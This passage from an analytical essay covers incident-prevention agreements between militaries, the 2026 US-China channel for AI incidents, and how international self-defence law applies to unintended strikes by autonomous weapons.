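All four agreements help a state explain its actions, but none entitles the other side to inspect the evidence. They are useful partly because they give officers practice in dealing with each other. When something worse happens, officers who have met every year to argue about minor collisions have some idea of whether their counterparts usually tell the truth.

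Washington and Beijing also have hotlines, but with a poorer record. After the 2001 collision, the American ambassador had trouble for hours reaching anyone senior in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have compared such arrangements to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed, meaning that the arrangements would make the crews of American ships and aircraft bolder near China's coast. Pottinger and Turpin make the opposite complaint, that American fear of accidents makes Chinese pilots bolder.

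### Rules for autonomous incidents

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would create a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. The article argues that such measures would not solve every problem, but that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants.

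The 1972 rules need some changes to serve as a model for uncrewed boats, because they depend on a captain who reads signal flags, feels responsible for a collision and can explain himself at the next meeting. An uncrewed boat must have the rules built into its software, or an officer ashore who can answer radio calls for it within seconds. A useful agreement would probably require each side to disclose which craft can fire without approval, mark them, and give the other side a radio frequency for reaching their controllers. Armed forces may resist disclosing which craft can fire without approval, because an adversary would value knowing which boats are unsupervised.

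The article considers the most basic obstacle to be a country's lack of confidence that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. A more confident country has less reason to take risks with automation and presumably gives up less by accepting limits on it, so agreements would be easiest to reach with the countries least likely to take those risks anyway.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise does not cover the warning software that would inform such a decision, and it includes no way to verify compliance. It still has some use, because if a nuclear weapon went off without an order, a government that had publicly promised human control could not easily claim that its machine had been authorized to set it off.

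### What became of the US-China AI channel

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the presidents met in Washington later that month, American officials announced plans for an incident line. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the statements that followed committed both sides to a channel for AI incidents and, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports, to faster work on military crisis communications. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

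By November, the United States and China were still only planning a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the channel. A week later, in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote that Trump and Xi might discuss setting it up when they met in Shenzhen. She describes the usual model for such a channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987, which remain open around the clock, and warns against copying their limitations.

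Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which carries the account of China's Xinhua news agency, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

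Taken literally, that would be a much larger commitment than the 2024 nuclear statement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the name Trump prefers for AI.) The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems, and that nobody has explained how much human involvement is enough. Human control could mean that a commander approves a whole operation or each strike. Neither government has published rules or a way to check compliance.

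No public report by late November seems to say that the channel was working. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would sit at each end. The second question is more urgent for accidental war because the officials in charge so far, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, run trade relations. If an American drone boat fired on a Chinese frigate, an admiral would have the answers, and a message sent through the Treasury would arrive late. The promised work on military communications might fill that gap.

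The presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the earlier Straits Times article, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A staffed telephone line is a much more modest request. In a crisis, one side could use it to tell the other that nobody had ordered the shot, but could not prove it over the line unless both sides had agreed beforehand on what would count as proof.

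### Force against an attack that nobody intended

If Sudland believes Norland, even partly, international law leaves open whether Sudland may still use force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but neither article mentions intention.

The International Court of Justice has suggested that intention matters without settling the point. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, it said it knew too little about the circumstances and possible motives of some Nicaraguan border raids to decide whether they counted as armed attacks. In 2003, in a case Iran brought over American strikes on its oil platforms, the court considered a missile that had hit a tanker sailing under the American flag. The missile came from more than 100 kilometres away, so it could not have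 been aimed at that specific ship and was set only to hit some target in the area. The court did not accept that Iran had carried out an armed attack on the United States.

If a missile strike counts as an armed attack only when the missile was aimed at a particular state, strikes by an autonomous weapon that chooses its own targets might never count, even if they sank many ships. William Taft, then the State Department's legal adviser, made a similar objection to the 2003 judgment, arguing that a state should not escape the consequences of an attack by making it indiscriminate. His objection is persuasive when a state fires recklessly, but less so when a weapon fires even though its owner took every reasonable precaution.

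The requirement that self-defence be necessary probably settles most practical cases. If Norland's weapon is still firing, Sudland has to stop it, and its right to destroy the weapon can hardly depend on what Norland's ministers intended. If the weapon fired once and Norland has switched it off, there is no attack left to repel, and bombing Norland's airfields would be a reprisal, which the Charter forbids. The most important case is the one in between, where the firing has stopped but Sudland suspects that more is coming. Evidence of a malfunction then matters legally as well as diplomatically, because it helps show whether Sudland needs to use force. In the Oil Platforms case, the court also held that a state claiming self-defence has to prove that an attack took place.

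The law is just as unsettled when the victim's own equipment malfunctions, for example when Norland's radar shows missiles that do not exist. On a strict reading of Article 51, Norland's strike is unlawful, however reasonable the error, because no attack occurred. The United States took a more lenient view in 1988, when Vice President George Bush told the Security Council that the *Vincennes* had acted in self-defence. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested allowing for honest and reasonable mistakes in sudden, on-the-spot reactions.

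If Norland's mistaken strike were lawful self-defence, Sudland would have no right to resist it, which is absurd, since Sudland did nothing. Treating the mistake as an excuse avoids this problem, because the strike would remain wrongful and Sudland could defend itself, but Norland would bear less blame or none. The distinction would not stop the fighting, because both governments could still believe they were acting within their rights.

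An automated system has no honest beliefs, so a lawyer would have to ask whether the people who deployed it acted reasonably. That would include testing it against other states' machines, protecting it from intruders and making it possible to stop. A government could also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control. That plea fails if the state knowingly took the risk, and after the shootdowns of 2003 it is hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen an automated weapon misidentifying a target.

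The acts of a private company are not normally attributed to its state unless the state directed or controlled them. If a Norland company's AI agent harmed Sudland without such direction or control, Sudland would have no grounds to claim that Norland had attacked it, though Norland might still have failed in a duty to prevent the harm. But Sudland would first have to believe that the agent belonged to the company.
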